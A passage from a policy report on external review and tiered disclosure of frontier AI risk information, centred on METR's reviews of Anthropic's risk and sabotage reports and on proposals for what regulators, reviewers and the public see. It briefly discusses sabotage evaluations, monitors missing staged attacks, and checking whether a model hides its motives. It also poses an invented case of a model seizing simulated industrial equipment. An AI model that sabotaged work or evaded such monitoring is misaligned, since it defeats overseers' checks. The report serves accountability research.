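The same project found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

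The wording matters because a doubling of the rate of progress is one way for a model to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public sentence may well have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it left out how close the call was, and only someone with the private version could have noticed the omission.

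### Terms of access

The companies have negotiated different terms with METR for each project. The table shows what METR could see in each one and how much control the company had over what METR published.

| Project | What METR could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, internal review, sample data, written answers, one checklist interview | Checked the review for confidential information |
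| Anthropic reports, March and May 2026 | Internal reviews and written answers, plus the full text of the sabotage report | Could redact the review or veto it entirely |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models with raw chains of thought, private information from four companies | Could redact facts about itself or leave, but could not veto the report |
| Anthropic research speed, November 2026 | Full risk report, extensive internal data, about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public fact, but METR could say so and say whether it mattered |

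The November terms were the best for readers in one respect, because METR could announce the redactions and describe how much they mattered. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

### Reviewers' incentives

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits, where factories paid their own auditors. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It is funded mainly by foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments made over the previous six months, so it should be able to survive without any one company's goodwill.

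However, METR can't do this kind of work without the companies' cooperation. They give it large amounts of free model use and decide whether to give it access again. A reviewer in this position is probably more likely to soften a criticism or leave a redaction unchallenged than to endorse a conclusion it thinks is false. METR's footnote about unflattering claims describes roughly this kind of pressure.

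METR's reputation gives it reasons to be both accommodating and strict. Its *Progress Report* (2026) promotes its "unprecedented access" to the companies' models and information, and METR would have less to promote if the companies shut it out. But its reviews would be worthless if readers thought it approved whatever it saw, and it has repeatedly published criticisms of Anthropic's evidence. METR also exists because its staff and donors worry about losing control of AI. This might make it quicker to see danger, so a sceptical reader could reasonably want a second reviewer who starts from a different view.

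Companies also need to trust a reviewer that works with their competitors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. As in Ding's model, even the news that a review is taking place could help a rival. METR reported two security incidents in 2026 and believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either.

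### How far the reviews create accountability

The reviews help most with the second of the four questions, whether someone can check a claim. METR caught a miscounted survey and prompted Anthropic to correct what it believed about its own training. But METR often had to rely on the company's summaries, and it has acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. One voluntary interview would offer little protection against a company that wanted to deceive METR.

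METR also pushes for claims specific enough to be proved wrong. In March it complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could perform. It helps other overseers by sorting its objections by severity and stating which conclusions they affect. A regulator can use this information without reading the whole risk report, although a redacted review may not contain enough evidence for the regulator to disagree with METR.

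The reviews are weakest at ensuring that their findings have consequences. METR can persuade a company to revise a report or fix a vulnerability, but it can't impose a penalty or stop a release. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful accountability.

In its three reviews of Anthropic's reports up to May 2026, METR never rated an issue "critical", meaning severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic would have allowed a review with that rating to be published when it held a veto. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that the 2026 reviews were under way, so people could have asked about a review that never appeared. If a company had left the Frontier Risk Report pilot early, the public would have had no such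 sign that a review was missing.

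## Proposals for deciding who sees what

METR had to negotiate new terms for each project. Several groups have proposed settling such terms in advance by deciding which facts about an AI model everyone should see, which only a reviewer or regulator should see, and which can stay inside the company. These proposals rest on expert judgement, because nobody has yet compared how AI companies behave under different disclosure schemes.

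Most of the proposals recommend tiers of disclosure. So does *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people worked on several of the proposals. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, for example, is an author of three of those discussed here. The reasons given in the proposals for secrecy, and the points on which the proposals differ, are more informative.

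### Five reasons for secrecy

Developers might withhold a fact to prevent misuse, protect trade secrets, keep their systems secure, avoid speeding up a race or spare themselves embarrassment, and each of these reasons suggests a test.

| Reason | Test | What the developer can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Would the passage help someone do serious harm? | The result and the number of trials, without the method |
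| Trade secrets | Could a competitor copy something valuable from it? | Totals, ranges or ratios |
| Security | Would it help someone steal the model or get past its safeguards? | What the safeguards are for, and how well they worked once the company has fixed the weak points |
| Race pressure | Would a competitor speed up after reading it? | The danger, perhaps after a delay, without the technical progress behind it |
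| Embarrassment | Would readers merely think less of the company? | All of it |

The security reason for limiting access gets stronger as the detail increases. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes options for what a company gives outside evaluators, ranging from a list of its safeguards to the exact settings of its filters. The exact settings allow better tests but could help an attacker if they leaked. Disclosing even a single number can create race pressure. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internal deployments, warn that competitors might speed up their own research if they learned that a developer had shifted much of its computing power to internal use.

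Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy because an embarrassing disclosure harms the company only by letting people judge its conduct, which is the purpose of accountability. If embarrassment counted, companies that behaved worse would have a stronger claim to secrecy.

A company can nearly always find another reason for withholding an embarrassing fact. If its monitoring software missed three of ten staged attacks, for example, publishing the figure might encourage a real attacker, so the company has a genuine security reason to withhold it as well as an embarrassing one. An outsider can ask whether the company would have removed the figure if it had been favourable. A developer that boasted last year of catching ten out of ten attacks can't easily claim that the catch rate is now a security secret. The two reasons also become easier to tell apart once the company has repaired the software,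 because the security risk fades but the figure is still embarrassing.

### What governments and competitors would receive

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains its models, such as the architecture, data and computing power. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. For example, only governments would see a list of the biology papers in the training data, but all three groups would see the results of tests for dangerous biological abilities.

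A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. Developers could also pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.

Lead author Noam Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, and two co-authors were on its staff. The scheme would suit a large developer fairly well, since it keeps training methods from competitors and does not report to the general public. But a developer might dislike that competitors would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, which in Ding's model can make a rival speed up. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name, but concede that readers might still identify the developer from the tests.

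*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) borrows from the way security researchers report software flaws. A dual-use capability is one that could serve both attack and defence. The process has four steps:

1. A "finder", such as a developer, an outside tester or an academic, reports evidence of a dangerous capability to a government "coordinator".
2. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and sends it to the agency responsible for that kind of danger.
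3. "Defenders" in government and industry check the evidence and prepare. For a biological danger, they might include companies that make DNA to order.
4. The public learns of the capability after the defenders have had time to respond.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. Officials confirm the finding and use the model to find flaws and get them fixed. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, attacks using it achieve little. The scenario illustrates the plan but isn't evidence that officials would act this competently. The plan also built on a US executive order, since revoked, that required some companies to report test results.

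The two proposals disagree about training details. O'Brien and colleagues want to keep architecture, datasets and training techniques out of the reports because thieves might target them. Kolt and colleagues would send much of this information to government. The better choice probably depends on what the recipient has to do. A cybersecurity agency can warn a software company without knowing how a developer trained its model, but a regulator judging whether the model hides its motives may need those details, as METR did when it asked Anthropic about training pressure on its model's reasoning.

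### What the public would receive

Charnock and colleagues divide facts about internal deployments into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Their full list has 15 items, but they suggest starting with four questions that should cost a company little to answer:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
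- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the systems that train its leading models does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would publish general answers and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. They would publish a few facts, such as how an internal model relates to a public one, after a short delay. According to the paper, though, outsiders would struggle to check any of this without access to the companies' systems.

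*The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card and to certify that they follow the framework, with a penalty for lying about it. Anthropic had an interest in such a law, since it already published both documents and the rules would bind competitors that did not. But the proposal was stricter in one respect than that interest required, because it allowed redactions to system cards only to protect public safety or the model's safety and security. SB 53, which California passed later that year, also allows redactions to protect trade secrets.

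*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) separates openness about evidence from openness about capability, which is a good principle for the public version. A company can publish how many trials it ran, how it scored them and how uncertain the result is, while withholding the prompts that drew out the dangerous behaviour.

### How much outsiders would verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. At level 1, the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Only at level 4 could they rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Outsiders would get a summary or redacted version of the audit, while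 the board and sometimes the regulator would get the full audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that audit, evaluate or insure AI, and would gain business if companies adopted the plan.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, continuously rather than for a few weeks. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether each redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the board, and eventually to government.

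The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed this idea. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*) reported on 12 September that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised such access in an essay. Amodei conceded that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment. By December, Amodei's proposed principles for legislation included embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Legislation would matter because a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation. Aswad (2026, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

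Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving claims less weight when their evidence is confidential. Under their rules for conference papers, a claim counts in full if its evidence is public, and with qualifications if only vetted reviewers have seen the evidence. If not even reviewers can see it, authors may mention the claim but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. A regulator could apply the same rule to risk reports, so that a company could withhold evidence from reviewers but could not then rely on it to make those arguments.

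### One finding, three readers

An invented case shows how the tiers might work. A developer tests a model on a simulated water-treatment plant. Without safeguards, the model takes control of the equipment in 6 of 40 attempts, each time through the same previously unknown flaw in one manufacturer's product. With safeguards, it fails all 40 times. The developer had tested the model a month earlier and found nothing, because staff stopped each attempt after an hour. Between the two tests, its engineers used the model freely.

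On the day of release, the public would read:

> The model took control of simulated industrial equipment in 6 of 40 attempts without safeguards and in none of 40 with them. We missed this ability a month ago because we stopped each attempt after an hour, and our staff used the model during that month without extra restrictions. To prevent misuse, we are withholding the name of the equipment and the method of attack until the manufacturer fixes the flaw, or for 90 days at most. An external reviewer has read the full text.

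A reader can work out that 40 failures are weak reassurance, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing 40 times in a row. The company would most like to cut the sentence about the missed ability, but that sentence stays because it reveals nothing an attacker could use.

The external reviewer would receive the full report, the records of all 80 attempts, a list of every test the company ran on the model, and the reason for each redaction. The reviewer could also run the model, without its safeguards, on the company's premises. The reviewer could then find out whether the staff had again stopped too soon, or had run other simulations and left them out.

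The regulator would receive the full report and the reviewer's complete findings. It would also learn which manufacturer was affected, when the developer warned that manufacturer, and what restrictions now apply inside the company. The regulator would not need a working copy of the attack, which could go only to the manufacturer and the government's cybersecurity agency.

The developer could delay the whole public statement if it had not released the model. Even a vague mention of industrial equipment might send attackers looking for the flaw, and a competitor might learn how far the developer had got. The delay would be justified only while the manufacturer was using the time to fix the flaw, and the developer would have to tell the reviewer and regulator from the start. Once customers could use the model, they would need to know straight away what the result was with safeguards in place.

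A biological danger would need different treatment. No manufacturer can issue a fix for the human body, so the method might have to stay secret for many years. But nobody could learn how to make a weapon from the number of successes, so keeping the method secret would not justify hiding the result.

### Objections to confidential channels

A regulator that hears mainly from companies, in private, may come to see the risks as they do. Kolt and colleagues would reduce this danger by giving independent experts much of the same safety information, so that they could notice if officials ignored it. The regulator could also publish how many reports it received, how many it queried and how long it took to respond. These figures would not measure the quality of its questions, but they would make it hard for the regulator to justify a year in which it asked none.

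Overload is a more practical problem. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At 100 reports, each staff member would handle about 7 a year, at $80,000 per report, which leaves time for a serious investigation. At 1,000, each would handle about 67, at $8,000 per report, and have less than a week for each. Vague rules would increase the number of reports, because a company that fears a penalty for not reporting will report everything. If most reports turned out to be trivial, a standard form and clear thresholds for urgency would help more than extra staff.

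Any channel can also leak. Officials can limit the damage by collecting only what they need, and O'Brien and colleagues would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Judging by Ding's model, a competitor may learn too much just from knowing that a report exists. Fixed dates could solve part of this problem, because if every large developer files a report each quarter, competitors learn nothing from the fact that one was filed. But anyone who learns of an extra report between the usual dates will know that something has happened.

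The most serious objection is that confidential reports might replace public ones. A developer could tell critics that the regulator has everything, and publish less each year. Voluntary promises offer little protection because companies can word them loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks for a promise to share information with governments, because the company wrote only that it "may" or would "aim to" do so. A law could prevent this substitution by setting the public minimum first and treating confidential reports as an addition to it. Chan makes a similar distinction in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, noting that the public version of a document can contain more redactions than the version for a government client.

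### How publicity affects self-scrutiny

If a company has a public duty to disclose whatever it finds, its managers may prefer not to look. Kolt et al. and Charnock et al. both raise this concern, and it follows from Polinsky and Shavell's model of testing. The effect may extend well beyond formal tests. For example, an engineer who expects a journalist to read her memo may not write that the monitoring system is useless. Chan adds that companies pressed to prove that their models behave as promised might make the promises vaguer or drop the difficult ones.

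Publicity can also improve conduct. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and developers may want to be seen as the most responsible in the industry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI safety. If regulators kept confidential logs of tests, researchers could compare how many tests companies run on each model before and after a duty to publish begins.

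A compromise would be to publish the company's conclusions and the list of tests but keep drafts, interviews and internal criticism confidential, as the nuclear industry's inspectors do with what operators tell them. The list is essential because a company could otherwise hide a bad result by not mentioning the test that produced it.

### The burden on small firms

Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure rules favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over far more revenue. Perault works for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, but the arithmetic supports the point. If the paperwork needed five people at $300,000 each, it would cost 0.3% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 15% for one with $10 million.

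Perault would replace most of these duties with a short fact sheet listing details such as the model's release date, supported languages and scores on standard tests. This would help customers choose a product, but it would include almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Exempting small firms deals with the cost more directly. Anthropic suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and the American state laws set theirs at $500 million in revenue.

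Exempting small developers leaves a gap, because they may eventually build dangerous models too. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the danger comes from a specialised tool for designing biological molecules, which a fairly small developer might well make. The rules could exempt such a firm from the quarterly paperwork but still require it to report a dangerous finding.

Perault also raises a constitutional objection that confidentiality would not remove. A US federal appeals court has held that the First Amendment limits what a government can make companies disclose, even if only officials will read it. Companies have a stronger case against a law that makes them give opinions than against one that requires uncontroversial facts. A duty to report that a model succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts therefore seems more likely to survive a challenge than a duty to speculate about future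 disasters.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise that someone who meets certain conditions will not face a particular legal penalty. Kolt and colleagues want one for developers, so that reporting a problem does not expose them to liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes one for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a limited exemption from competition law for companies that share safety information with one another.

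The protection for developers needs the most care. A law could forbid officials to use a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it but let them act on evidence from other sources, much as the aviation scheme does for pilots. But if filing a report cancelled all liability for a break-in, a careless company could escape the consequences. The people it had harmed should still be able to sue. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies sharing test results should risk neither regulatory liability nor damage to their reputations, which goes too far, at least if the purpose is accountability as well as early warning.

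### Random checks and expiry dates

A regulator could discourage false redactions by reading the full text behind a random sample of redactions. If it checked one in five, the share of readings that engineers repeated in Gujarat, a company with one improper redaction would have a 20% chance of being caught. With five, the chance would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The panel proposed by Vishwarupe and colleagues would do something similar. Its members would check that withheld material is sensitive enough to justify the restriction, and could reclassify it if not.

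Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report had only five redactions, so an official could check every one. The larger problem is evidence that never enters the report. Random checks would do more good if officials drew tests from the company's complete log, asked for the records of each, and compared them with the public report. A company could still keep a test off the log, but employees would know about it, and an embedded evaluator might notice.

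Each redaction would expire on a set date unless the company gave a new reason for keeping it, so the burden of justifying secrecy would fall on the company. For example, a flaw in a monitoring system might stay secret until the company had fixed it, for at most 90 days, and a training method might stay secret until competitors had published something similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies a similar idea to audit findings, which would cease to be valid when their main assumptions no longer held.

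Information that someone could misuse should never be published automatically when its confidentiality expires, because a missed deadline could release instructions for a weapon. An official would have to review each passage first and consider what an attacker could learn by combining it with passages already released, since two harmless details may be dangerous together.
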